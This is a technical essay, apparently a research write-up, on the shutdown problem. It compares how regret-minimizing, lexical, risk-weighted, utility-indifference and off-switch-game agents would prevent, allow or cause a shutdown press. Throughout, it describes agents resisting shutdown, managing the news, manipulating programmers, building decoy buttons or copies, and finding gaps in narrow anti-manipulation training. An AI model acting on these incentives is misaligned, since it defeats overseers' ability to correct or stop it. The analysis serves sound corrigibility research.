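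An agent's preferences about the button form a cycle only if the results are arranged in an unusual way. Let A, B and C in the table be Prevent, Leave and Cause, with 0 standing for a press. Each action then has a one-in-three chance of a press, and the cycle remains if we change those chances slightly so that Prevent's is the lowest and Cause's the highest. The agent prefers Prevent to Leave, Leave to Cause, and Cause to Prevent. Thornley's assumption that an agent never takes an action it ranks below another would rule out all three, so the agent needs some other way to choose. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extend the theory to larger sets of options. They show that an agent with cyclic preferences between pairs then need not keep switching between options endlessly or lose all its money in a series of trades.

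### Why minimax regret does not favour Leave

Suppose that Prevent always stops a press, Cause always brings one about, and after Leave the human might or might not press, however carrying on would turn out. In each state, Leave then gives the same result as either Prevent or Cause, so it has the same regret as that action. Since the human might go either way, Leave's maximum regret equals the larger of the maximum regrets of Prevent and Cause, so Leave is never strictly best.

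With matched results, the same holds when neither manipulation is certain to work, as in the first test state. The extra states are those where the human presses after every action or after none, and they bring no regret. The largest regrets depend on what carrying on might yield, compared with 0 for shutting down:

| Possible results of carrying on | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
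| +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Prevent |
| +10 or −4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | Prevent |
| +10 or −10 (the test lottery) | 10 | 10 | 10 | no preference |
| +10 or −20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | Cause |

The test lottery produces a tie because the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size, and the tie would remain if success had a probability of 99%. A small penalty for interfering breaks the tie in favour of Leave. In general, if each kind of manipulation lowers every outcome by c, the agent chooses Leave only when the possible gain and the possible loss differ by less than 2c.

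Good overseers help only if they are infallible. If they pressed the button exactly when carrying on would end badly, Leave would never cause regret, so the agent would choose it. But if the agent thinks they might press the button when carrying on would end well, and might fail to press it when carrying on would end badly, the table applies again, even if they are right 99.9% of the time.

### How other options change the choice

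The last row of the table violates Option Set Independence. If the agent could choose only between Prevent and Leave, Prevent's largest regret would be 20, when the human would have pressed and carrying on ends badly, and Leave's largest regret would be 10, when the human presses and carrying on would have gone well. The agent would therefore prefer Leave. Once Cause is available, Leave's largest regret rises to 20, because Cause would have avoided a bad result that Leave let happen. The agent is now indifferent between Prevent and Leave, and it chooses Cause.

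Halpern and Leung give an example in which a preference reverses completely. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy, and she can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both. These utilities fit their conditions:

| | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret, all three plans | Largest regret, last two plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 | |
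| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

On the first day she decides to play and then study. By the second day it is too late to study on both days. She plays again if she drops the option of studying on both days from her comparisons, but studies as planned if she keeps it. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that keeps such forgone options in its comparisons, and learns nothing new, never reverses its plans in this way.

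Because of this dependence, an option the agent never takes can determine what it does about the button. Two examples each add a bet to the test lottery as a fourth option. The first bet yields 15 if carrying on would go well and loses 100 otherwise. The second yields 5 more than the best of the three original actions if the overseers' decision after Leave would be right, and loses 100 otherwise.

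| Fourth option | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 10 | no preference |
| bet that carrying on would go well | 10 | 15 | 15 | Prevent |
| bet that the overseers would be right | 15 | 10 | 15 | Leave |

The agent never takes either bet, because each bet's largest regret is at least 100. A designer could in principle protect the button by always offering the second bet, but this protection would be fragile, because any new opportunity in the agent's surroundings could have the same effect as the first bet.

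### What these agents would pay

Now let carrying on be worth 10 for certain and shutting down 0, and suppose that Prevent surely works but lowers every outcome by c. If the human would not have pressed, the agent regrets Prevent by c. If the human would have pressed, it regrets Leave by 10 − c. A minimax-regret agent therefore chooses Prevent whenever c is below 5, however unlikely a press is. (A maximin agent would pay almost 10.)

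A cubic agent does consider the chance of a press. If that chance is 10%, the agent prefers Prevent when 0.1(10 − c)³ is greater than 0.9c³, which is true when c, the utility lost by choosing Prevent, is below about 3.25. An expected utility maximizer would prefer Prevent only when c is below 1.

| Chance of a press after Leave | Expected utility | Cubic regret | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
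| one in a million | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.78 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 3.25 | 5 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 6.75 | 5 |

Both regret-minimizing agents would therefore be harder to deter than an expected utility maximizer if developers expect to press the button rarely. When the chance of a press is 1%, the cubic agent would give up nearly 18 times as much as the maximizer. When a press is likely, the regret-minimizing agents would give up less than the maximizer, but still a large share of what is at stake.

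Evidence about the overseers can reduce the loss an agent would accept for Prevent. Halpern and Leung describe an agent that considers a set of probabilities, gives each a weight, and minimizes its largest weighted expected regret. It raises the weights of the probabilities that best fit what it observes. Suppose such an agent starts with equal weights on every possible chance of a press. It would at first accept a loss of up to 5 for Prevent, like the minimax-regret agent. After seeing its overseers press the button in 10 out of 100 similar situations, it would accept a loss of only up to about 1.04. If it instead updated each probability separately and left the weights unchanged, it would learn nothing from those cases and would still accept a loss of up to 5.

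### When the results are independent

The figures for minimax regret depend on the assumption of matched results. Suppose instead that each action starts its own chain of events, so that what the human would do after one action is independent of what they would do after another. In the first test state, the human might then press after Prevent but not after Leave.

If carrying on is worth a sure 10, the largest regret is now 10 for Prevent, Leave and Cause, so the three options tie. With a penalty of c for interfering, Prevent's largest regret rises to 10 + c, because the agent might incur the penalty and still be shut down. Leave's falls to 10 − c, so any penalty makes the agent choose Leave. With matched results, the agent would have accepted a penalty of up to 5 to choose Prevent, even though the lotteries are identical in the two cases.

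This safeguard is weak because it depends on the agent's beliefs about what would have happened, which developers would find hard to check, and because it disappears if Prevent is sure to work. An agent that treated every combination of results as possible would also have little reason to prefer one ordinary task to another, much like a maximin agent that can never rule out disaster.

Regret theory depends less on how the results are correlated, because it gives very unlikely combinations little weight. In the same state, the cubic agent would pay up to 4.66 for Prevent if the results are matched and up to 3.30 if they are independent. An expected utility maximizer would pay up to 4 in both cases.

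### Armstrong's correcting term

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference also violates Option Set Independence, but does so in order to make the agent indifferent to its button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility after a press is the shutdown utility S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here N is the utility function for normal work. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For the test lottery, the correction is 6 − 0 = 6. The agent's expected utility is then 6 whatever the chance of a press, so it has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause. If Prevent lowers every outcome of carrying on by 1, the correction also falls by 1, so Prevent is worth 5 with or without a press. The agent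 then chooses Leave, as it would for any reduction, however small.

The violation arises because shutting down has no fixed value. Suppose a new task becomes available and raises the value of carrying on from 6 to 9. The value of shutting down rises to 9 as well. An agent that ranked a sure 7 above shutting down now ranks it below, although neither option has itself changed. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise, but he points to the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

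One of those faults is the incentive to manage the news, as when the agent builds an arm that presses the button after a losing coin toss. This incentive can be strong. In the test lottery, if the agent installs a device that presses the button whenever carrying on would end badly, the only cases without a press are successes. The expected value rises from 6 to 10, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 4 to get the device. With a 1% chance of success, the value would rise from −9.8 to 10.

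The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose the agent's goals are mistaken, which is the situation people want a shutdown button for, and the overseers would therefore press it exactly when the agent is about to achieve what it counts as a success. The cases without a press are then all failures by the agent's standards, and leaving the overseers alone is worth −10. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent would have an incentive to modify its programmers so that they no longer react this way.

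*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reproduced the coin example in a simulation of an agent that makes cars. With this kind of correction, the agent always built the arm and took the gamble, even at unfavourable odds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call the underlying pattern "effective disbelief". An agent whose reward is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet does not reduce its reward. The corrected agent likewise bets as if the shutdown button will not be pressed. According to *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the button is not pressed and destroys a million if it is, even if a press is almost certain.

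The proof goes further and shows that any form of indifference faces a similar problem. It considers two conditions:

- *Sane bets.* If two actions give the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference.* If one action has higher expected utility than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it.

The original example is about bets on a war, but a commenter turned it into a choice about shutdown. The agent can behave in a way that alarms or reassures its overseers. It also chooses between a long project, which is better if the agent keeps running, and quick work, which is better if the agent is stopped.

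| Action | Utility if no press | Utility if pressed | Chance of no press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, long project | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Alarming, quick work | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, quick work | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, long project | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The first condition requires the agent to prefer the second action to the first and the fourth to the third. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third to the second and the first to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so an agent with transitive preferences must violate one of the conditions. Armstrong's correction keeps weak indifference and gives up sane bets.

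The same commenter doubted that we should want the first condition. Suppose an AI could raise human intelligence through careful research or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. If both plans leave almost no chance of the button being pressed and the virus works sooner, the condition favours the virus.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news. Armstrong and O'Rourke develop this idea with a robot that is meant to give wristbands only to adults at a concert and later sell drinks to people wearing them. Because the robot is rewarded for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. One remedy is to base its reward for each drink on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot cannot change who would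 have received one under that policy, so it serves only people it believes to be adults.

This reward is poorly suited to shutdown because it depends on what would have happened, whereas people want a button that works in the actual world. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an alternative that rewards the robot only for customers whose identification a human checks at random. The robot cannot influence which customers are checked and does not benefit from giving wristbands to the wrong people.

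Soares and colleagues also found that the agent is unwilling to give up anything to make its subagents obey shutdown commands. This fault seems harder to fix. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids it but still takes bad gambles. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, in which the reward for shutting down equals what the agent expects once it has reached the button. That agent may still avoid the button or turn itself into an agent without one.

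*Human Control* (2023) identifies conditions under which utility indifference works. The agent's behaviour must keep the human vigilant, the agent must remain able to obey regardless of its earlier actions, it must treat every human instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside. The second condition excludes the problem with subagents by assumption, since the agent may no longer be able to shut everything down if it has built machines that don't respond to the button.

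## Agents that rank some goals absolutely above others

Regret-minimizing agents can depart from expected utility by violating Option Set Independence, whereas an agent with lexical preferences violates only continuity. It ranks its goals in order, and a lower goal counts only when the agent's options tie exactly on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Economists also call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no number of gains on a lower goal adds up to a gain on a higher one.

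### What a strict ranking keeps

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved a version of the expected utility theorem without the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his theorem, which says that an agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if its preferences can be represented by giving each outcome a list of utilities, one for each level of priority. To compare two lotteries, the agent averages each entry over the possible outcomes. It prefers the lottery with the higher average at the first entry where the two lists differ. Ordinary expected utility is the case in which the list has one entry.

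Suppose an agent prefers every lottery with no chance of a certain disaster to every lottery with any chance of it. It also prefers lottery X to lottery Y, neither of which risks the disaster. Continuity requires some mixture of X and the disaster to be as good as Y. But every mixture that includes the disaster is worse than Y, and X alone is better, so no mixture is as good as Y and continuity fails.

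A lexical agent satisfies Better Chances because each entry in its list is an ordinary expected utility. Raising the chance of X at the expense of Y moves each entry towards X's, so the first level on which X and Y differ decides both whether the agent prefers X to Y and whether it prefers the higher chance of X. A maximin agent, which also lacks continuity, violates Better Chances. If a lexical agent is indifferent between two lotteries, their expected utilities match on every level, so moving probability between them changes nothing and the shifting condition holds. Option Set Independence holds because the list depends only on the lottery. The First Theorem therefore applies in full to a lexical agent that looks ahead and does not care about manipulation as such.

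### A one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe

An agent might first minimize the chance of a catastrophe and then maximize the number of facts it discovers. Suppose it would discover a million facts on average if it carried on and none if it shut down. In the first test state, Prevent, Leave and Cause therefore yield 900,000, 500,000 and 100,000 facts on average. The agent's choice depends on where it sees a risk of catastrophe, however small. The table gives the chance of catastrophe after each action, in billionths.

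| Source of a one-in-a-billion risk | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrying on | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Cause |
| shutting down | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Prevent |
| both equally | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Prevent, for the facts |

If the risk comes from carrying on, the lexical agent gives up 400,000 facts to cause its own shutdown, and it would also give up 400 trillion. An expected utility maximizer that considered a catastrophe as bad as losing a trillion facts would treat the risk as equivalent to losing 1,000 facts and choose Prevent. If the risk comes from shutting down, perhaps because the agent is monitoring a chemical plant, the lexical agent prevents a press no matter how many facts it must give up.

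Only harm to its top-ranked goal can deter this agent. In either of the first two cases, it would leave the button alone if interfering itself raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 billionths. Its overseers would also struggle to predict which way it would interfere, since that depends on the ninth decimal place of its estimates.

In the test lottery, if −10 counts as a catastrophe, the agent chooses Cause in both states because Cause has the lowest chance of −10.

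### Obedience on the top level

A designer could instead use the top level to protect the shutdown button. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that helps a human with a task while the human tells it to shut down or stay on. They want the robot never to block a shutdown the human has ordered, and never to cause one when the human has told it to stay on. They also want its preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about the task, so that the command works like an emergency stop.

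This independence makes the robot's utility the sum of two parts, one for whether it shuts down and one for its work. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can then obey commands to shut down and to stay on, whatever its task, if and only if the shutdown part depends on the command. Suppose the robot could gain at most d on its task by disobeying. If the shutdown part were fixed, it would have to favor shutting down by more than d for the robot to obey the first command and favor staying on by more than d for it to obey the second, which is impossible.

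Training may not teach the robot to make its choice depend on the shutdown command. If the examples of human preferences leave out the command, the robot learns whichever choice is more common in them, so it always favours shutdown or always resists it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building a bonus for obedience into the robot and letting it learn only the value of the work.

For a single task, the bonus for obedience only has to exceed the range of the task's value. If that value runs from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, but a robot with three tasks could gain up to 30 by disobeying. No finite bonus works for every number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make the difference between good and bad work irrelevant. The robot avoids both problems if it compares its options on obedience first, and on the total value of its work only if they tie. Benavoli and colleagues show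 that this rule meets all their requirements.

Their model takes the command as given, so the robot can defy an order to shut down but cannot stop the human from giving one, which is what Prevent does in Thornley's framework. Suppose we let the robot influence the command and judge the results on the same two levels. It will obey whether or not the button is pressed, so all three actions tie on obedience and the robot chooses between them based on the work. With the original test lottery, it chooses Prevent in both states. So an agent that always obeys orders can still have a reason to keep people from giving them.

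A slight risk of failure makes this worse. Suppose the shutdown mechanism has a one-in-a-billion chance of jamming after a press, and a jam counts as disobedience at the top level. Prevent then has the lowest chance of disobedience, so the robot would give up any amount of work to avoid receiving an order it might fail to carry out.

### Non-manipulation on the top level

What the obedient robot lacks is an objection to manipulation itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, whose negative result came up earlier, Aran Nayebi also proposes a design that supplies one. The agent has five goals, in this order:

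- deferring to the human by waiting for approval before it acts
- keeping the off switch as usable as it would have been if the agent had done nothing
- telling the truth
- avoiding large or irreversible side effects
- doing its task

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. The weights are finite, with gaps large enough that the task cannot outweigh the safety goals as long as the task's value stays within a fixed limit. If that value stays between -10 and 10, and any side effect incurs the full penalty of 1, weights of 400, 300, 200, 100 and 1 satisfy his conditions.

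In his game the agent can disable the switch and act (roughly Prevent), wait for the human (roughly Leave), or turn itself off (roughly Cause). Leave scores +1 on the top goal, and the other two options score −1. Counting only this goal and the task, the agent values Prevent at −394.6, Leave at 403 and Cause at −399.4 in the first test state, so it chooses Leave. Carrying on would have to be worth more than 2,000 to change that choice.

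This agent maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies continuity. The First Theorem does not apply to it because it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. When two trajectories differ only in what it did at the button, it prefers the one in which it waited. The theorem would not apply to an agent that ranked non-manipulation absolutely above its other goals, for the same reason.

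| Agent | Continuity | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Choice in the first test state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer with no aversion to manipulation | yes | yes | Prevent |
| Catastrophe first, then facts | no | yes | Cause or Prevent |
| Nayebi's weighted goals | yes | no | Leave |
| Non-manipulation first, then the task | no | no | Leave |

Nayebi also proves a bound for agents that learn their goals imperfectly. In a single round, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a harmful side effect is at most a constant times its combined error, which is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest mistake in the learned utility. With the weights above, the constant is about 0.02, so if the combined error is 1, the chance of any of these failures is at most about 2%.

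Nayebi's bound for longer runs is much harder to use. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor per step and M is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The margin for the side-effects goal is smaller than that goal's weight, and his other conditions make M more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, which excludes the patient agents that Thornley's Third Theorem concerns.

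### Too narrow or too weak

Thornley worries that a trained aversion to manipulation may be too narrow. He imagines a training process that lowers an agent's reward whenever it blocks a human's access to the shutdown button. The agent eventually stops doing this, but it may have learned to avoid only the methods its trainers penalized, rather than manipulation in general. A capable agent could still mislead people about its behaviour, threaten them, recruit another agent, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. No simple formula separates manipulation from everything else, so training could realistically produce only a set of specific aversions.

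He also worries that an aversion strong enough to hold throughout training might fail in deployment, when the agent discovers an opportunity far better than any it has met before. The Third Theorem makes both worries more serious, because a patient agent will often make large sacrifices to influence its button, including the effort of searching for methods its trainers overlooked.

If an agent ranks non-manipulation absolutely above its task, no opportunity, however good, can outweigh non-manipulation. Developers could not confirm this ranking by watching the agent, because any finite set of choices that fits it also fits a large enough finite weight on non-manipulation. They would have to build the ranking into the agent, as both Nayebi and Benavoli et al. propose for their designs.

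Ranking a goal absolutely above others does not fix a goal that is defined too narrowly. Suppose an agent's top-ranked goal is to avoid blocking the shutdown button, but building a decoy button doesn't count as blocking. Building the decoy then ties with leaving the button alone on that goal, and the agent builds the decoy because doing so serves its task better. The agent has as much reason to look for such gaps as it would if it had no aversion to blocking the button.

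Nayebi's goal of keeping the switch usable is meant to cover every method of tampering. It penalizes any difference between the chance that the switch will work after the agent's action and the chance if the agent had done nothing. Cutting the power and installing a decoy both lower that chance, so the agent avoids both without needing a list of forbidden methods, at least if it correctly predicts their effects. But the penalty also applies to actions that raise the chance. If the switch breaks by itself, repairing it raises the chance that it works from 0 to 1 and incurs a penalty of 300 with the weights above, far more than any task could offset. Soares and colleagues, however, wanted corrigible agents to tend to repair such safety measures.

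Thorstad questions whether developers need to train this specific aversion. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that respects human preferences will care whether it obeys or evades a request to shut down, even if everything else is equal. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation once someone has made the request. In his view, Thornley's difficulty arises only for agents that would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings, and Thornley has not shown that agents will ignore them.

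This reply is fair for the period after a request. Before a request, an agent that cares only about honouring requests is like the obedient robot, which can avoid an unwelcome order by making sure that nobody gives it. The agent's respect for human preferences would have to extend to requests that people have not yet made, and it would still have to be strong enough.

### When nothing ties

A top-level goal broad enough to cover every form of manipulation creates a different problem. Suppose an agent first minimizes the chance that anything it does will interfere with its shutdown button, and only then tries to discover as many facts as possible. One research plan has a 1.0-in-a-trillion chance of accidentally cutting the button's power, and another has a 1.1-in-a-trillion chance. The agent picks the first plan even if the second would yield a thousand times as many facts. Two real plans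 almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the number of facts may never affect the agent's choice.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that ranked a rule such as "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. For example, a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off.

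Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with an agent that moves around a small grid, where leaving certain squares carries a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting square, the agent gives up a large reward to take the safer route. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it takes the one with more reward. Such ties are easy to arrange on a grid. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

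An obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can violate Transitivity. Suppose an agent ranks lower risk above learning more facts, but ignores differences in risk of up to one in a million. Plan A carries no risk and yields 1 fact, plan B carries a risk of 0.8 in a million and yields 2 facts, and plan C carries a risk of 1.6 in a million and yields 3 facts. The agent prefers B to A and C to B, because it ignores the difference in risk within each pair and chooses the plan with more facts. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 1.6 in a million, which is too much to ignore.

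A fixed limit avoids the cycle. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends that AI systems discard any action that breaks a constraint, for example on privacy or severe safety risks, before weighing softer goals such as helpfulness. For the fact-finding agent, a limit of one in a million on the chance of catastrophe would let fact-finding affect its choices again, and would also restore the ordinary reason to resist shutdown. If carrying on has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, all three actions are within the limit and the agent chooses Prevent.

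At higher risks, the agent's choice depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose carrying on has a two-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. In the first test state, Prevent has a 1.8-in-a-million chance, which breaks the limit, while Leave just meets it, so the agent chooses Leave. In the second state, Prevent just meets the limit, so the agent chooses Prevent. Shakerinava and colleagues note that agents with constraints of this kind violate independence as well as continuity. This agent also violates Better Chances and, like the square-root agent, leaves the button alone only at certain probabilities.

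Exact ties are common if the top goal concerns the agent's own choice instead of its consequences, because the agent knows for certain whether it is choosing Prevent. Nayebi's top goal works this way. It gives the same score to every option that involves waiting for approval, so the other goals can decide between them. But a rule about choices protects the button only against the acts it specifies, which is again Thornley's worry about narrowness.

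Nayebi's goals for the switch and for side effects do concern consequences, and small differences in those consequences cause trouble even with finite weights. If the smallest possible side effect counts as 0.001 instead of 1, the weight on that goal must exceed 20,000 to keep the task from outweighing it. He suggests either rounding every side effect up to a multiple of some fixed increment or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up penalizes the smallest side effect as much as a full increment, which could discourage useful work. With a threshold, many small changes could add up to a large one without any penalty, because the design measures side effects one step at a time.

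## Agents that plan several steps ahead or can ask a human first

In the examples so far, the agent makes only one choice, at its button. A useful agent would usually face more choices if it kept running, and it might be able to consult its overseers before it acts. An agent that satisfies independence, such as an expected utility maximizer, can plan these later choices and will still agree with the plan when the time comes. An agent that violates independence can come to prefer a different choice from the one it planned.

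### A plan the agent will not want to keep

Suppose shutting down is worth 5. If nobody presses the button, the agent will choose between a sure 3 and a gamble that yields 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The agent follows Buchak's rule with r(x) = x², so it weights each improvement by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. Once it knows that nobody has pressed the button, it takes the sure 3, because the gamble is worth only 0.8² × 4 = 2.56.

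Now let the agent plan ahead, when the chance of a press is 80%. The two plans are then worth:

- sure 3 if no press comes: 3 + 0.8² × 2 = 4.28
- gamble if no press comes: 0.96² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 4.33

So the agent would rather plan to gamble. All the results of carrying on now fall in the worst fifth of the possibilities. The agent gives that fifth extra weight but spreads the weight almost evenly within it, so the gamble's higher average of 3.2 outweighs its risk. The same reversal happens whenever the chance of a press is above about 52% but below 100%. An agent that maximizes expected utility would choose the gamble both before and after.

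Buchak compares three ways of handling such conflicts. A naive agent follows whichever plan it currently likes best, without considering whether it will stick to that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and picks the best first step, taking its later choices as fixed. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if it later prefers something else.

Backward Induction, the First Theorem's condition about looking ahead, is naturally read as requiring sophisticated choice. But a resolute agent can also meet the condition as worded, because it correctly predicts that it will keep to its plan.

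A resolute agent may still fall outside the theorem's setting, in which the agent's action changes only the chance of a press. Its plan depends on how likely a press was, so it might take the sure 3 after Leave and the gamble after Cause. The lottery it faces when the button is not pressed would then differ between the two actions.

In this example, the difference has little effect:

| Chance of a press | Value to a sophisticated agent | Value to a resolute agent | Resolute agent's plan if no press comes |
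|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.02 | 3.02 | sure 3 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 | sure 3 |
| 70% | 3.98 | 4.02 | gamble |
| 90% | 4.62 | 4.65 | gamble |
| 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | none needed |

Both agents choose Cause in both test states, as they must, since shutting down is better than every possible result of carrying on.

As long as r is convex, Leave is never better than both Prevent and Cause for agents that plan ahead in other examples too. A sophisticated agent makes the same later choice whatever the chance of a press was, so the earlier argument about convex curves applies to it. A resolute agent has one convex curve for each plan and, at each chance of a press, follows the plan whose curve is highest. The maximum of several convex curves is also convex, so the same argument applies to this agent.

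### When foresight changes the choice

The two kinds of agent can still disagree about which way to interfere. Return to the original test lottery, with shutting down worth 0 again, and add one option: if no press comes, the agent can take a sure 2 instead of the lottery. At that point it will choose the lottery, which it values at 2.8. In the second test state, where the chances of a press are 50%, 70% and 100%, the actions are worth:

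| Agent | Choice if no press comes | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice at the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | test lottery | −0.30 | −0.59 | 0.00 | Cause |
| Resolute | sure 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.00 | Prevent |

The sophisticated agent causes its own shutdown because it expects to gamble later and currently dislikes that gamble. A naive agent chooses Prevent, intending to take the sure 2, but then gambles if nobody presses the button. It ends up with a prospect worth −0.30 by its original preferences, when it could have had a sure 0.

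As Buchak notes, a sophisticated agent can influence its later choices only indirectly, for example by removing options. Here it would give up to 0.5 units of utility to rule out the lottery in advance, and would then choose Prevent. A developer who removed that risky option for safety would likewise turn an agent that seeks shutdown into one that resists it.

Weighted utility and disappointment aversion also violate independence, so agents that follow those rules can change their plans too. But both rules satisfy betweenness, so sophisticated and resolute agents make the same choice about the button. As a press becomes more likely, any plan better than shutting down loses value, and any worse plan gains value but never becomes better than shutting down. Both kinds of agent choose Prevent if at least one plan is better than shutting down, and Cause if every plan is worse.

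### What changing plans costs

The philosopher R. A. Briggs objects that a sophisticated agent with Buchak's preferences can knowingly give up a sure gain. A set of numbers from Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, makes the case concrete. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets, and the agent chooses between two options:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
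|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent values every dollar equally and r(x) = x². It values the safe option at $1,000 and the risky one at $990.10, so it chooses the safe one. If it first learned that the ticket was between 1 and 11, it would value the risky option at about $1,653 and switch. If it learned that the ticket was higher, both options would pay $1,000. Finding out before choosing therefore gives it the same payoffs as the risky option, and a sophisticated agent would pay up to $9.90 to avoid finding out.

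Briggs's version adds a small payment for accepting the information. If the payment is $5, accepting leads to a prospect worth $995.10, so the agent still refuses and takes $1,000. But it could have accepted the information and the $5, chosen the safe option whatever it learned, and received $1,005 for certain.

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when a better one is available, but denies that the $1,005 is available to a sophisticated agent, because there is no single moment at which the agent can choose the whole sequence of actions that leads to it. The agent is like two people with different preferences, each doing the best they can given what the other will do. The result may be worse for both than some alternative, even though neither has made a mistake. If we instead regard the agent as one decision-maker that persists through time, resolute choice is the natural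 method, and a resolute agent collects the $1,005.

She acknowledges that, given her reply, a defender of her rule can't both accept sophisticated choice and hold that standards of rationality apply to the agent over time. Training that rewards good results would tend to penalize an artificial agent that turns down free money, but this need not remove its risk-weighting. The training could instead make the agent resolute, and in the example above, the resolute agent is the one that resists shutdown.

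Briggs also argues that the rule makes decisions harder to simplify. An expected utility maximizer can calculate a single value for carrying on and reuse it whatever the chance of a press. Buchak replies that her agents can simplify too, provided that they group outcomes that are adjacent in value. In the first example, every result of carrying on was worth less than the 5 for shutting down, so the agent can compare its two plans without knowing shutdown's exact value, as long as it is at least 4. In the test lottery, shutdown lies between the good and bad results of carrying on, so the agent can't use this shortcut.

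A planner might take the shortcut anyway and replace everything that would happen after the button is left unpressed with its value at that point, 2.8. In the second test state, Prevent, Leave and Cause would then be worth 0.70, 0.25 and 0, so the agent would choose Prevent. An agent that plans this way no longer follows Buchak's rule for the decision as a whole. It treats a press and no press as two sure amounts, so it always prefers a higher chance of the larger one. Better Chances then holds at the button, and the agent manipulates the button as the First Theorem predicts.

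### The off-switch game

Agents that can consult a human may have a reason to leave the button alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

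A human who never errs allows the action exactly when it would do more good than harm. A robot that defers to this human therefore keeps every good result and gets 0 in place of every bad one. Deferring is better than acting at once by the expected harm it avoids, and better than switching off by the expected benefit it keeps, so its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of these two amounts.

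*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident, but it disappears only when Rob is certain.

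The result of the off-switch game depends on the link between the human's decision and the value of the action. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would give a mixture of acting and stopping, and an expected utility maximizer could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. The same holds in Thornley's shutdown-influencing states, where leaving the button to people can't improve the results of carrying on. The off-switch game doesn't contradict his theorem, because it describes a different choice, made by an agent with a particular goal.

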